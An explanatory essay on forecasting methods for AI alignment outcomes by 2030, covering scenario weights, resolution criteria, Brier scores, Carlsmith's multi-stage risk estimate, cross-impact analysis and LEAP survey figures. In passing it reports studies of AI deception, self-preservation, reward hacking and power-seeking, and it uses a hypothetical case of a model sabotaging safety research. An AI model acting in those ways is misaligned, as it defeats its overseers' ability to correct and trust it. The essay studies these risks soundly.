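# How reliable are probability-weighted scenarios for AI alignment outcomes by 2030?

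## What is a probability-weighted scenario, and how can one be right or wrong?

A probability-weighted scenario is a description of how the world might look at a given date, with a probability that it will come true. Scenarios for artificial intelligence (AI) are often set in 2030, and they range from a slowdown in technical progress to people losing control of AI systems. Governments, survey institutes and individual researchers all write scenarios, though some choose not to attach probabilities.

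### Scenarios, weights and partitions

People who write scenarios often do not mean them as forecasts. The IPCC, the United Nations panel on climate science, defines a scenario in its *Glossary S* as a plausible description of how the future may develop, based on a consistent set of assumptions, and states that it is neither a prediction nor a forecast. *AI Scenarios 2030* (2026), from the British Government Office for Science, describes five futures against which officials can test their policies. It leaves the likelihood of each one out of its scope, on the grounds that calculating probabilities does not resolve deep uncertainty, where even the range of possible outcomes is unknown.

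A forecaster can give each scenario a weight, which is its probability. The weights make sense as a set only if the scenarios cover every possible outcome and no two can both come true. The weights then add up to 1.

The five British scenarios overlap and leave out some possible futures. In "Slow Burn" and "Open Frontier", AI progress slows, with limited disruption in the first and considerable disruption in the second. In "Augmented Growth" and "Transformation Economy", progress continues, and people stay involved in most tasks in the first but are pushed out of them in the second. In "Take-Off", progress accelerates sharply and misaligned systems pose severe risks. The Government Office for Science expects the real future to contain elements of all five and perhaps to move from one to another. The overview mentions misaligned systems only under "Take-Off", so a 2030 in which progress continues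 without accelerating but misaligned systems still pose severe risks has no obvious place on the list. The method makes such gaps likely. For the original 2023 set, the office combined five uncertainties with two extreme outcomes each, which gives 32 combinations. It removed the incoherent ones and had experts vote for the five most diverse and informative of the remaining 13. This is a sensible way to help policymakers imagine different futures, but anyone who spread 100% over the chosen five would give the other eight coherent futures a probability of zero.

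One fix is to choose a single measurable quantity and divide its whole range into intervals. Another is to ask which scenario will fit best. The Forecasting Research Institute's recurring survey of AI experts, the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, offered respondents scenarios of slow, moderate and rapid progress by 2030. A critic objected in a forum post, *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's "Longitudinal Expert AI Panel" survey* (2025), that respondents could not choose "none of these". One of the survey's authors replied that the question asked for the "best matching" scenario, so a world with even less progress than the slow description would still count as slow. This roughly restores a partition, but "slow" then covers near-stagnation as well as the fairly capable AI in its description, and a reader who sees only the label and its weight may not realise this.

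A scenario's probability also depends on how detailed it is. Some scenarios describe only the state of the world in 2030, while others, such as the widely read *AI 2027*, describe events step by step. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of the field, presents arguments for and against including intermediate steps. They force critics to identify the step they find implausible, but a chain of individually plausible steps can be implausible as a whole. Arithmetic supports this objection, since ten steps that each have an 80% chance, given the ones before, have only about an 11% chance of all happening. A step-by-step scenario can therefore be a good guide to the general direction of events and still deserve a very low probability as written.

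### Four things an "alignment outcome" can mean

Alignment is the degree to which an AI system pursues what its developers and users intend, and misalignment is the failure to do so. Uuk, Koivula and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI*, separate alignment from control. They argue that a system that robustly pursues its developers' objectives stays controllable, but that people may also keep control of an unaligned system if the safety measures around it are good enough. "Some AI systems are misaligned in 2030" and "people have lost control of AI by 2030" are therefore different events, and a forecaster can call the first nearly certain and the second very unlikely without contradiction. The phrase "alignment outcome" has at least four meanings, and forecasts are much easier to check under some of them than others. A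 forecaster therefore needs resolution criteria, which are rules fixed in advance for which observations make the forecast true or false.

The most modest meaning is the measured behaviour of models. Researchers place a model in a test and record whether it, for example, deceives them or exploits a flaw in the scoring. A forecast about this is easy to settle if the forecaster names the test, the score and the date. It is much harder to know what the score represents. Uuk and colleagues reviewed 19 studies of properties such as strategic deception, self-preservation and autonomous replication. They asked whether each study measured the intended property, whether it covered the whole of that property, and whether the result would carry over to real use. No study rated highly on real use. They judged the evidence for most of the properties "weakly plausible", a grade for its quality and direction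 that they stress is not an estimate of probability. The systems tested dated from mid-2025 or earlier. *SysAdmin* (2026), a study of power-seeking in AI models, distinguishes single unsanctioned acts in a controlled setting from loss of control, in which humans can no longer reliably correct a system or shut it down.

LEAP has a usable criterion for incidents in deployment: an AI-driven event that causes at least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage. But according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026), the causes that forecasters had in mind included errors in critical infrastructure, cyberattacks and people who deliberately use AI as a weapon. An AI system that does what a malicious user wants could meet the criterion without being misaligned, at least towards that user. So the question measures harm from AI in general, not just harm from misalignment.

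Forecasts of "a loss-of-control incident" have the opposite problem. A policy practitioner quoted in *Signals in the Noise* (2026), a study of how outsiders might detect such incidents, calls loss of control "poorly defined to date", and read literally, the term already covers a chatbot that gets around one of its own guardrails. The study also describes the Institute for Security and Technology's scale of warning levels from 0 to 5. Unless a forecast specifies a level on a scale like this, one reader may think it has already come true while another thinks it is far from coming true. Counts of incidents also depend on who reports them. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) lists incident reporting among the new requirements in the European Union and California, and these rules could raise the count even if the systems behaved no worse.

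The exact wording of a forecast can determine whether it counts as right or wrong. A LEAP survey asked when the United States, the United Kingdom or the European Union would restrict the initial public release of an AI system on safety grounds. In June 2026, two days after the survey closed, the US government suspended foreign nationals' access to two models from the developer Anthropic. The Forecasting Research Institute ruled that this did not count because the models had already been released. Someone who had predicted only that governments would start to restrict AI models could have claimed to be right.

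A third meaning is a judgement that researchers have solved the technical problem, but this has no usable criterion so far. Boaz Barak (2026), in *It’s 2030 and we fucked up. How did it happen?*, writes that "we have not solved the alignment problem for AI models" and lists dishonesty, disobedience and reward hacking (meeting the letter of a task while missing its point) as remaining faults. He does not say what a solution would look like, and he notes that misalignment has several dimensions, so a threshold on any one of them would miss the others. He also asks readers not to take the year in his title literally, which is reasonable in an essay, but a forecast needs a fixed date to be scored. A forecaster could instead make a metaprediction, a forecast of what a panel of experts will say in 2030, but it would be scored against the panel's opinion.

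The last outcome, catastrophe, depends heavily on the threshold. LEAP defines it as the death of more than a tenth of humanity within five years, which at today's population is more than 800 million people. *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence*, an expert study from MIT, counts any of three outcomes as a catastrophe: more than one million deaths, more than $100 billion in damage, or the collapse of democratic norms. Because a loss of that size would be only a "major harm event" for LEAP, the two studies' probabilities of catastrophe aren't directly comparable. Deciding whether AI caused a catastrophe is also harder than counting the deaths. Some LEAP forecasters thought AI would be so involved in every route to disaster that they could hardly imagine a catastrophe without it.

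### From scenario weights to a single risk

Forecasters often reach a figure for catastrophe by way of scenarios. They ask how likely each scenario is, then how likely a catastrophe would be if that scenario came true (a conditional forecast), and combine the answers:

P(catastrophe) = sum over all scenarios of weight × P(catastrophe given that scenario)

With invented numbers for three rates of AI progress, the sum looks like this.

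| Progress by 2030 | Weight | Risk in that scenario | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow | 0.3 | 0.1% | 0.03% |
| Moderate | 0.5 | 0.5% | 0.25% |
| Rapid | 0.2 | 2% | 0.40% |
| Total | 1.0 | | 0.68% |

The rapid scenario is the least likely of the three but supplies 59% of the total. If the true risk under slow progress is twice the forecaster's estimate, the total rises only slightly, to 0.71%. The same error about rapid progress raises it to 1.08%. The total therefore depends mostly on the forecaster's judgement about rapid progress, which is probably the scenario they understand least.

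The formula holds only if the scenarios cover every possible future and don't overlap. Suppose the forecaster forgot a fourth scenario with a weight of 0.05 and a risk of 10%. With the other weights scaled down to sum to 0.95, the total is 0.95 × 0.68% + 0.05 × 10%, or about 1.15%. Including the forgotten scenario raises the estimate by more than two thirds. If scenarios overlap, the sum counts the same future twice.

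The formula also offers a simple check on published numbers, since the total risk can never lie outside the range of the conditional risks. The LEAP experts' figures pass this check, because their 0.3% for an AI catastrophe by 2030, which the Forecasting Research Institute's *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026) cites, falls between their figures for slow and rapid progress. These are medians over many people, so the formula need not hold exactly between them. Numbers that pass are consistent with each other but could still all be wrong.

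### Scoring a set of weights

Once 2030 has come and one scenario has happened, the usual measure of error is the Brier score, which Glenn Brier proposed in 1950. It is the sum of the squared differences between each scenario's weight and its outcome, which is 1 for the scenario that happened and 0 for each of the others. Scores range from 0 for a perfect forecast to 2 for a forecast that gave full weight to a scenario that did not happen.

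If a forecaster gives slow progress a probability of 0.2, moderate 0.5 and rapid 0.3, and progress turns out to be moderate, the score is 0.2² + (0.5 − 1)² + 0.3² = 0.04 + 0.25 + 0.09 = 0.38. Someone who knew nothing and gave each scenario one third would score 0.67 whatever happened, which is worse than 0.38. But the forecaster's weights would have scored 0.78 if progress had been rapid and 0.98 if it had been slow, both worse than 0.67.

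The Brier score has the useful property that forecasters do best, on average, by stating what they believe. If p stands for a person's real beliefs and q for the weights they announce, the score they should expect is

sum of (q − p)² + 1 − sum of p²

Only the first term depends on the announced weights, and it is zero when q equals p. The rest is the unavoidable penalty for not knowing the future, which is 0.62 for the weights above. So even if those weights were exactly the true chances, they would beat equal weights by only about 0.05 on average, and would lose to them half the time.

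A forecaster is well calibrated if stated probabilities match frequencies, so that about 20% of the events given a 20% chance happen. A single outcome is weak evidence of calibration because either result is consistent with a weight of 20%, though one occurrence would refute a weight of exactly zero. Ten forecasts at 20% help only a little, because a well-calibrated forecaster could easily see anything from none to four of them come true. With a hundred independent forecasts at 20%, the typical error from chance falls to about four percentage points. But forecasts about AI in 2030 are seldom independent. Many depend on how fast capabilities improve, so they tend to succeed or fail together, and ten of them may provide only as much evidence as two or three independent ones.

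Good forecasts need discrimination as well as calibration, meaning that they give higher probabilities to the events that happen than to those that do not. If 30 of 100 events will happen, a forecaster who gives every event a 30% chance is perfectly calibrated but gives no information about which 30 will happen. Another forecaster might give 90% to the 30 events that happen and 60% to the 70 that do not. These forecasts discriminate perfectly but are badly calibrated, and a reader who trusted the 60% forecasts would prepare for many events that never happened. The Brier score penalises both poor calibration and poor discrimination.

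### Would they say it again, would others agree, and is it true?

The word "reliable" covers three separate questions about a forecast. One is whether the same people would give the same number again. *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022), a survey of machine-learning researchers, recontacted people who had answered an earlier survey and found their forecasts of human-level machine intelligence stable over time. Stability in a group can hide individuals who moved in opposite directions. It is also not always good, because forecasts should change when there is news. Change without news does count against a forecaster, because a person who says 2% on Monday and 10% on Friday, having learned nothing in between, has no settled estimate to report.

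Experts in LEAP often disagree with one another. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) splits the variation in their forecasts into the uncertainty each person expressed and the disagreement between people, and each accounts for roughly half. A reader who consults one expert therefore misses a large part of the spread, however wide a range that expert gives. Agreement would also be limited evidence that a forecast is right, since experts who read the same papers and talk to one another can share a mistake.

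The remaining question, and the most important one for a decision about AI safety, is whether the probabilities match what happens. Repeating a survey or polling more people cannot answer it, because that takes a record of many forecasts with clear criteria and known results. No such record can exist yet for outcomes in 2030, so for now the evidence has to come from how accurately the same people, or people like them, forecast earlier outcomes.

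## How are probabilities assigned to scenarios?

Planners have disagreed for half a century about whether to assign probabilities to scenarios at all. Those who want probabilities can ask people for them directly or derive them from smaller judgements, and every method has a typical way of going wrong.

### The dispute over weights

Herman Kahn and his colleagues at the RAND Corporation, which advised the American military, began using scenarios for planning in the 1950s. According to Millett (2009), *Should Probabilities Be Used with Scenarios?*, Kahn wrote hypothetical sequences of events leading to nuclear war and used them to convince the US Air Force that different sequences could have very different outcomes. He did not mean them as forecasts, so he did not need probabilities. Two corporate planners, Ian Wilson of General Electric and Pierre Wack of Royal Dutch Shell, later asked Kahn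 whether the method would work in business. Both then described end states instead of sequences of events. Wilson's team assigned intuitive probabilities to four futures for the American consumer market in 1980. Wack's team wrote two futures for the international oil market up to 2000, without assigning probabilities. Shell's version became famous, and Wilson stopped using probabilities when he moved to the consultancy SRI International.

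Wack believed that companies relied too heavily on statistical forecasts, and that a scenario with a probability attached would look like another forecast. Planners in his tradition add that managers tend to prepare only for the scenario with the highest weight, although an unlikely one may matter more. They also report that teams can usually agree on which scenarios are plausible but rarely on how probable each one is. That is a good reason to expect trouble with weights, but a team that leaves them out stops noticing that its members still disagree about the probabilities.

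Shell's planners also had a more basic objection, which Derbyshire, Feduzi and Runde share in *Borrowing from Keynes’ A Treatise on Probability* (2023). Weights require a complete list of outcomes, and nobody can write one for a distant future that may hold possibilities no one has imagined. The standard way of building scenarios adds to the difficulty. A team picks two very uncertain factors, gives each a low and a high extreme, and writes a story for each of the four combinations. In Derbyshire and colleagues' example, a mining company that supplies battery makers uses extremes of 20 and 100 million for electric car sales, and −2% and 15% for the interest rate. If sales reach 60 million and the interest rate is 4%, none of the four scenarios has happened. Weights that add up to 1 across the four would leave no probability for the futures in between, which are probably the most likely. Dividing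 each factor's range into intervals would close the gaps, but most of the futures covered would then look little like the stories written for them.

*The Scenario Culture* (2019), a paper on scenario analysis in climate, energy and law, mentions another way to fix an incomplete list of scenarios, which is to add a "something else" scenario and give it a probability. The list is then formally complete, but the forecaster must judge the probability of things they have not thought of, and can hardly say how likely a catastrophe would be if one of them happened.

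The main argument for assigning probabilities is that readers weight the scenarios anyway. In Millett's experience, planning teams and executives drift towards the scenarios they find most interesting, which tend to reflect the company's culture and wishes. If they have to state probabilities, they must consider likely futures they would rather ignore, and colleagues can challenge their reasons. Millett draws on more than 100 projects, most of which used probabilities, so he knows the method well but also has a stake in it. He does not compare teams that used probabilities with teams that did not. He recommends that an organisation use them if it has the time and its managers are comfortable with them.

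The same disagreement arose over the IPCC's greenhouse gas scenarios. The panel assigned no probabilities to the emissions scenarios it published in 2000 or to the four pathways that replaced them in 2014. *The Scenario Culture* suggests two reasons for not assigning probabilities to the pathways. Political and social behaviour is very hard to predict over many decades. Governments also run the IPCC and may change their policies in response to a scenario, so publishing a scenario can change how likely it is. This second problem also applies to AI, since a widely believed 20% chance of losing control of AI by 2030 might lead to precautions that lower it.

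Leaving out the weights also has drawbacks. A reader who treats four pathways as equally likely gives the one with the highest emissions a 25% chance, which nobody estimated. If the panel had written a fifth pathway, that chance would have been 20%. Britain's National Grid also publishes energy scenarios without probabilities, and in 2014 one of its managers said the company liked to think of them all as equally plausible. As *The Scenario Culture* points out, that description already suggests that none is more likely than another. Omitting a scenario because it seems too improbable is also a judgement of probability.

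I think the objection to incomplete lists is correct, but it applies more to careless weights than to weights in general. Planners don't need weights if they only want to test whether a plan would survive several different futures, but anyone who wants to know which of two dangers is greater needs at least rough ones.

### Asking directly

The simplest method is to ask experts how probable each scenario is. *The Scenario Culture* describes two ways to make this more rigorous. In the Sheffield Elicitation Framework, experts first make separate estimates and then discuss them, after which an impartial observer forms a probability distribution for the group. In Roger Cooke's "classical model", experts also answer questions about past events to which only the organiser knows the answers. The organiser can then see who is well calibrated and correct for biases. For AI in 2030, test questions that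 resemble the real one are hard to find. An expert who can accurately estimate last year's benchmark scores may still be a poor judge of whether people will lose control of AI.

A number obtained this way does not show what evidence is behind it. Derbyshire and colleagues retell an example about a woman considering bets on three tennis matches. She knows a great deal about the players in the first match and expects it to be very close. She knows nothing about the players in the second. In the third, she knows that a professional is playing an amateur, but not which is which. She may well give each player a 50% chance in all three matches, although her evidence is very different in each, and learning which player is the professional would nearly settle the third. Likewise, a 5% chance of an AI catastrophe could come from months of study or from a quick guess.

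Derbyshire and colleagues therefore want planners to rate factors by the amount of evidence about them, which the economist John Maynard Keynes called evidential weight, instead of assigning probabilities. But a forecaster can give both. Saying "5%, and I would not be surprised to say 15% next month" is more informative than giving either the estimate or the caveat alone.

People can also answer a direct question without working through the reasoning. Someone who gives 10% to a catastrophe may not have noticed how many separate things must go wrong first, or may have pictured one vivid route to it and ignored the others. The usual remedy is to break the question into parts.

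### Multiplying the stages

Joe Carlsmith's *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022) estimates the probability that AI systems seeking power against people's wishes will cause an existential catastrophe, one that drastically reduces the value of humanity's future. The estimate runs to 2070, four decades beyond 2030. It concerns systems that outperform the best humans at some tasks that bring power, such as hacking or scientific research. These systems also make plans and understand what they could gain from power over people. Carlsmith splits the question into six conditions and gives each a probability that assumes all the earlier ones hold.

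| Condition, by 2070 | Probability |
|---|---|
| It is possible and affordable to build such systems | 65% |
| There are strong incentives to build them | 80% |
| Aligned systems are much harder to build than misaligned ones that still look attractive to deploy | 40% |
| Some deployed systems seek power and cause more than $1 trillion of damage | 65% |
| This grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power | 40% |
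| That loss is an existential catastrophe | 95% |
| All six | about 5% |

This layout lets critics say exactly where they disagree. The overall probability is much less certain than any single row suggests. When Carlsmith used low and high estimates for the conditions, it ranged from about 1% to about 40%, and he writes that his central estimate moved between 1% and 10% with his mood. He also regards the overall figure as a lower bound, because a catastrophe could happen without all six conditions, and he would add perhaps one or two percentage points to account for this. In May 2022 he raised his overall estimate to more than 10%.

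Nate Soares, in *Comments on Carlsmith's “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”*, objects that the number of stages largely determines the answer. Someone who wants to appear reasonably uncertain will give each stage a probability near 50%. The product of n stages is then near 1 in 2ⁿ, or 12.5% for three stages and 1.6% for six. People in this debate call this error the multiple-stage fallacy. Carlsmith had anticipated the complaint and rewrote his argument with three stages, which again gave about 5%. But he had deliberately kept the two versions consistent, so their agreement is only weak evidence that either is right.

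Multiplying the probabilities of successive events is valid if each probability assumes that all the earlier events have already happened, but people find this hard to imagine. Suppose that three safeguards must fail before there is a catastrophe, and that the institutions in charge are equally likely to be competent or incompetent. Each safeguard has a 20% chance of failing under competent institutions and an 80% chance under incompetent ones. Each therefore starts with a 50% chance of failing, and a careless forecaster multiplies 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 to get 12.5%. But if the first safeguard has failed, the institutions are probably incompetent, so the chance that the second fails rises to 68%. If the second fails too, the chance for the third is 76%. The correct probability that all three fail is 0.5 × 0.68 × 0.76, or about 26%, more than twice the careless forecaster's estimate.

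When Soares tried the exercise himself, he got 77% from Carlsmith's three stages and 69% from the six. He took the gap as a sign that even he had not raised the later probabilities enough. But with the same six stages, Soares arrives at 69% and Carlsmith at 5%, so his objection can't explain most of their disagreement, which must be about AI and how people will respond to it.

The estimate also depends on which outcome the forecaster breaks down. Soares sketches an argument in which humanity survives only if it has at least 20 years to prepare, the technical problem is fairly easy, and researchers deal with it competently. Someone might give these conditions 50%, 75% and 60%, which leaves a 22.5% chance of survival. The same cautious person could therefore get a 5% risk of catastrophe from Carlsmith's list and a 77.5% risk from this one. Carlsmith replies that the survival argument works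 only if all three conditions are necessary, and people might survive without one of them. He adds that some predictions do require many separate things to happen and should get a low probability for that reason. Both points seem right to me, and they suggest that a forecaster can check the estimates by breaking down catastrophe and survival separately. If the two results do not add up to 100%, at least one of the lists is wrong.

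*‘Dissolving’ AI Risk*, Bates's entry for an essay contest, kept Carlsmith's structure but replaced the single number at each stage with a range of opinions. Bates surveyed 42 people from online communities interested in AI risk and asked about a catastrophe at any time after the invention of artificial general intelligence. Multiplying the average answers gave a risk of 18.7%. Bates then had a computer pick one respondent's answer at random for each stage, multiply the answers together, and repeat this 5,000 times. The risk was below 3% in about half of the runs.

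A low probability at one stage lowers the whole product, and no later stage can raise it again. Four stages at 60% and one at 10% give a total of 1.3%, and adding a final stage at 100% leaves it at 1.3%. Bates concludes that we probably live in a world where the risk is low. But each run mixes different people's opinions, so a result of 1% shows that some combination of answers gives 1%, which is much weaker than evidence that the world is safe. Picking answers at random also breaks the links between stages, because a run may combine a pessimist's answer about alignment with an optimist's answer about whether people can contain a misaligned system.

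The headline figure of 1.6% is also a problem because it is a geometric mean, a kind of average in which very small values count heavily. About 5% of Bates's runs had a risk of 50% or more, and these alone contribute at least 2.5 percentage points to the ordinary average. Bates acknowledges that the ordinary average is much higher than the headline figure and sensibly asks readers to look at the whole distribution. But someone who has to bet on the outcome needs one number, and 1.6% would be too low based on the survey's data.

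Survey respondents also estimated the total risk directly, which allows a small test of Soares's objection. The direct estimates averaged 23.2%, while multiplying the stages gave 18.7%. Among the 14 respondents who called themselves experts, the figures were 39.1% and 29.6%. Multiplying the stages gave the lower result in both cases, as Soares would expect, but the sample was small and the gap is modest compared with the disagreement between respondents.

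### Cross-impact analysis

A chain of stages describes a single path, but scenarios usually involve several events that may happen in any order and make one another more or less likely. In cross-impact analysis, experts estimate the probability of each event and its effect on the others. The Millennium Project's *Futures Research Methodology* describes a program that Gordon and Hayward wrote for this purpose at the University of California, Los Angeles, in 1968, with effects expressed on a scale from −10 to +10. The program picked an event at random, determined whether it happened, adjusted the probabilities of the events it affected, and continued until it had covered every event. It repeated this process many times. The share of runs in which a particular combination of events occurs can serve as the weight of that scenario.

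With only two events, the calculation is simple enough to do by hand. Let A be the event that AI systems carry out most of the research at a leading AI company by 2030, and B the event that a serious loss-of-control incident happens by then. In this invented example, an expert gives A a probability of 0.4, B a probability of 0.25, and B a probability of 0.5 if A happens. The probability of both is then 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.20. This leaves 0.4 − 0.20 = 0.20 for A without B, and 0.25 − 0.20 = 0.05 for B without A. The remaining 0.55 goes to the scenario in which neither happens.

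| | B happens | B does not happen | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| A happens | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.40 |
| A does not happen | 0.05 | 0.55 | 0.60 |
| Total | 0.25 | 0.75 | 1.00 |

These weights also imply that if AI systems do not take over most of the research, the chance of an incident is 0.05 ÷ 0.60, or 0.083. Many experts would not notice this. If the same expert gives B a probability of 0.2 without A, the answers are inconsistent, because the total probability of B would then be 0.4 × 0.5 + 0.6 × 0.2 = 0.32, and the expert has already said 0.25. The expert has to change at least one number but cannot tell which from the arithmetic alone.

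Jackson and Lawton (1976), in *Some probability problems associated with cross-impact analysis*, set out the requirements that such a set of probabilities must meet and expressed misgivings about how analysts were using the method. In the example, the probability of B given A can't exceed 0.625, because even if B happened only together with A, the probability of both would be 0.25, and 0.25 divided by A's 0.40 is 0.625. Checking events two at a time can miss inconsistencies. Suppose an expert gives each of three events a 50% chance and says no two of them can happen together. Any two of these events are consistent, but all three would need a total probability of 150%.

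Software can turn contradictory answers into tidy results. For example, a program might raise the probability of B to 0.5 if A happens and leave it at 0.25 otherwise. If A has a 40% chance of happening, B will happen in 35% of the runs where the program decides A first. An analyst might take the rise from 25% to 35% as a discovery about how the events interact, and it could be one if the expert ignored A when estimating B. But if the expert already took A into account, the program has counted A's influence twice.

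The method also requires many judgements. Millett describes a version, developed by the research organisation Battelle, that handles up to 24 factors, each with two to four possible states. Twenty-four factors form 552 ordered pairs, and each pair requires several judgements. Few experts can have a considered opinion on all of them, so a large matrix is likely to contain many hasty guesses.

### Conditional forecasts and conditional trees

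A forecaster who cannot say much about 2030 may still know which earlier events would change their mind. In conditional elicitation, an organiser asks for the probability of one of these events, and for forecasts of the 2030 outcome if the event happens and if it doesn't. A conditional tree extends this to several events, with each answer leading to a branch that has its own questions.

The most useful questions are those whose answers could change the final forecast a lot. Suppose a forecaster puts the probability of a loss-of-control incident by 2030 at 5% and considers two questions that will be answered by 2028. The first is whether a company will catch one of its models sabotaging safety research. The forecaster gives this a 10% chance, and would raise the risk to 23% if it happened and lower it to 3% if it didn't. The second is whether a particular safety law will pass. The forecaster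 gives this a 50% chance, and would put the risk at 4% with the law and 6% without it. Weighted by probability, each pair of forecasts averages to 5%. But the answer to the sabotage question would move the forecast by an average of 3.6 percentage points, compared with 1 point for the law. The sabotage question should therefore come earlier in the tree, even though its answer will probably be "no".

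Conditional forecasts have the same weakness as chains of stages, which is that people may not change their minds enough when they are told to assume something. Carlsmith lists this as a possible bias in his own estimate. A forecaster who thinks sabotage is very unlikely may struggle to imagine how much else they would have to be wrong about if it happened.

Readers can also mistake a conditional forecast for a claim about causes. Forecasters might reasonably assign a higher risk of catastrophe to scenarios in which governments impose emergency controls on AI, because governments would probably impose them after something went badly wrong. That does not mean the controls increase the risk. An organiser who wants to know what a policy would achieve has to ask what would happen if governments adopted it for reasons unrelated to the danger. That question is harder to answer, and the answers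 are almost impossible to score.

Trees also grow quickly. Ten yes-or-no questions produce 1,024 paths, only one of which will happen. Forecasts for the other 1,023 can't be checked against an outcome, so even a large tree adds little to a forecaster's record.

### Simulation models

A modeller can replace some of these judgements with equations that describe how quantities such as computing power and the speed of research affect one another. The modeller gives each uncertain input a range of values and runs the model thousands of times, drawing new values from the ranges each time. A scenario's weight is the share of runs that end in it. The AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*, forecasts AI progress with models of this kind.

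A toy version shows how much the result depends on the equations. Suppose AI systems could automate AI research once some measure of their abilities had doubled eight more times, and that 48 months remain. Suppose too that the first doubling is equally likely to take any time from 4 to 12 months. If the doubling time stays constant, the systems reach the threshold in time only if it is 6 months or less, which happens in 25% of runs. If each doubling instead takes 10% less time than the one before, perhaps because better AI speeds up research, the first can take as long as 8.4 months, and the systems reach the threshold in time in 55% of runs.

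The only input that has changed is the assumed shape of the curve. Past data may not settle which shape is right, because the two curves look much alike over the first few doublings. More runs would make either percentage more precise but no more accurate. The modeller could weight the curves equally and report 40%, but choosing those weights is the kind of direct judgement the model was supposed to replace.

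Models of this kind are also better suited to forecasting capabilities than alignment. A long series of measurements may support an equation for how fast AI systems improve. No comparable data exist on whether a system much more capable than today's will do what its developers intend, so the modeller has to estimate that probability by judgment.

### Combining several people's numbers

Different people will produce different numbers whichever method they use, so a single weight requires a rule for combining them. The choice of rule can matter more than any individual estimate. Suppose three forecasters give an AI catastrophe probabilities of 0.1%, 1% and 20%. The mean is 7.0% and the median is 1%. A third common rule is the geometric mean of the odds, where the odds are the probability that something happens divided by the probability that it does not. The odds here are about 0.001, 0.0101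 and 0.25. The cube root of their product is 0.0136, which corresponds to a probability of about 1.3%.

The mean is the right rule if one of the three forecasters is correct and each is equally likely to be. It is also right for a single forecaster who is unsure which of several views is correct. Someone who thinks it equally likely that alignment is easy, with a risk of 1%, or hard, with a risk of 40%, should bet as if the risk were 20.5%. The geometric mean of the odds would give 7.6%, and a person who accepted bets at that price would expect to lose money. However, one extreme forecast can dominate the mean. In the example, the 20% forecast makes up 95% of the total, so if it was careless, the group's estimate is nearly worthless.

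The median protects against this, since it would still be 1% if the highest forecast were 90%. But it ignores how far apart the forecasts are, which loses information if the highest forecaster knows something the others do not. The medians for a set of scenarios also may not add up to 1. Suppose three experts assign three scenarios probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1; 0.1, 0.6 and 0.3; and 0.3, 0.1 and 0.6. Each expert's probabilities add up to 1, but the median for every scenario is 0.3, so the medians add up to 0.9. An analyst can scale them up to total 1, but the results are then no longer the medians of the experts' forecasts.

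The geometric mean of the odds treats the forecasters as equals whose errors are proportional, so that a forecast is as likely to be ten times too low as ten times too high. It gives forecasts very close to 0% as much influence as forecasts very close to 100%. It also responds sensibly to new evidence. If everyone agrees that a new fact doubles the odds, the combined odds double too, which is not generally true of the mean. But the result depends heavily on whether people can tell tiny probabilities apart. If the lowest forecaster had said 0.001% instead of 0.1%, the combined figure would fall from 1.3% to about 0.3%, while the mean would barely move. A single answer of exactly zero would make the combined figure zero. Bates had to change answers of 0% and 100% to 1% and 99% before converting them to odds.

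No rule for combining forecasts is best for every group. If the forecasters have studied the same question with similar care, I would start from the median or the geometric mean of the odds. If they disagree because they hold different theories of how AI will develop, and nobody can yet tell which theory is right, the arithmetic mean describes the situation better. A published weight should therefore come with the rule that produced it and the spread of individual answers, so that a reader who sees "1%" also learns that one forecaster in three said 20%.

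## What probabilities have been published for AI outcomes by 2030?

Researchers have published only a few sets of probabilities for AI outcomes by 2030. The figures range from 0.08% to more than 60%, mainly because they refer to different events, such as the death of a tenth of humanity, a government decision, or an improvement in AI capabilities.

### Catastrophes and smaller disasters

The most detailed recent forecasts of an AI catastrophe come from LEAP. Its panel includes AI scientists, policy researchers, economists, people from industry, and superforecasters, who have been exceptionally accurate in past forecasts. In Wave 9 (19 May to 10 June 2026), the Forecasting Research Institute asked how likely AI was to directly cause a catastrophe that kills more than a tenth of humanity within five years. Respondents answered separately for slow and rapid AI progress up to 2030.

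The median expert put the probability of a catastrophe by 2030 at 0.08% if progress is slow and 1% if it is rapid. For 2050, the figures were 1% and 5%. The institute describes the difference between slow and rapid progress as roughly fivefold, which is right for 2050 and 2100, but the ratio for 2030 is 12.5.

The larger ratio is also fragile. If the median expert had said 0.2% for slow progress instead of 0.08%, the ratio for 2030 would have been five, and few people can reliably tell those two probabilities apart. The 1% estimate for rapid progress is probably more informative than the ratio.

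It also covers only a short period. The rapid scenario describes what AI can do by 2030, so a catastrophe by then would have to happen before those abilities arrive or very soon after. This may be why the experts, who put the risk up to 2050 at five percent, placed four of those five percentage points after 2030. Optimists and pessimists on the panel agreed that faster progress is more dangerous because it leaves society less time to adapt. They disagreed about whether a disaster would grow large enough to meet the definition, since some expected smaller disasters to prompt protective rules first.

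LEAP also asked about a much smaller disaster, an AI-driven event that causes at least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage. The median expert gave it a 62% chance of happening by 2050, the median superforecaster 70% and the general public 35%. Assuming such an event happens, experts and superforecasters both gave a 25% chance that it would come by 2031 and a 50% chance by 2035.

That one-in-four figure assumes that a major harm event happens, so it isn't the overall chance of one by 2031. If the assumption is that an event happens by 2050, the experts' overall chance for 2031 is 0.62 × 0.25, or about 16%. If the assumption is only that an event happens at some point, the overall chance could be higher, but it can't exceed 25%. Either way the calculation is rough, because it combines medians from different questions.

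In Wave 9, the median expert and the median superforecaster both gave a 50% chance that the United States, the United Kingdom or the European Union would restrict the initial public release of an AI system on safety grounds by 2030. The experts gave a 25% chance by 2028 and 75% by 2034. Those who expected an early restriction pointed to Anthropic's decision to withhold its Mythos model, and to enforcement powers under the EU's AI Act that were due to take effect in August 2026. Those who expected a later one argued that companies' voluntary restraint makes government action less necessary, and that governments usually regulate how people use a product rather than whether a company may release it.

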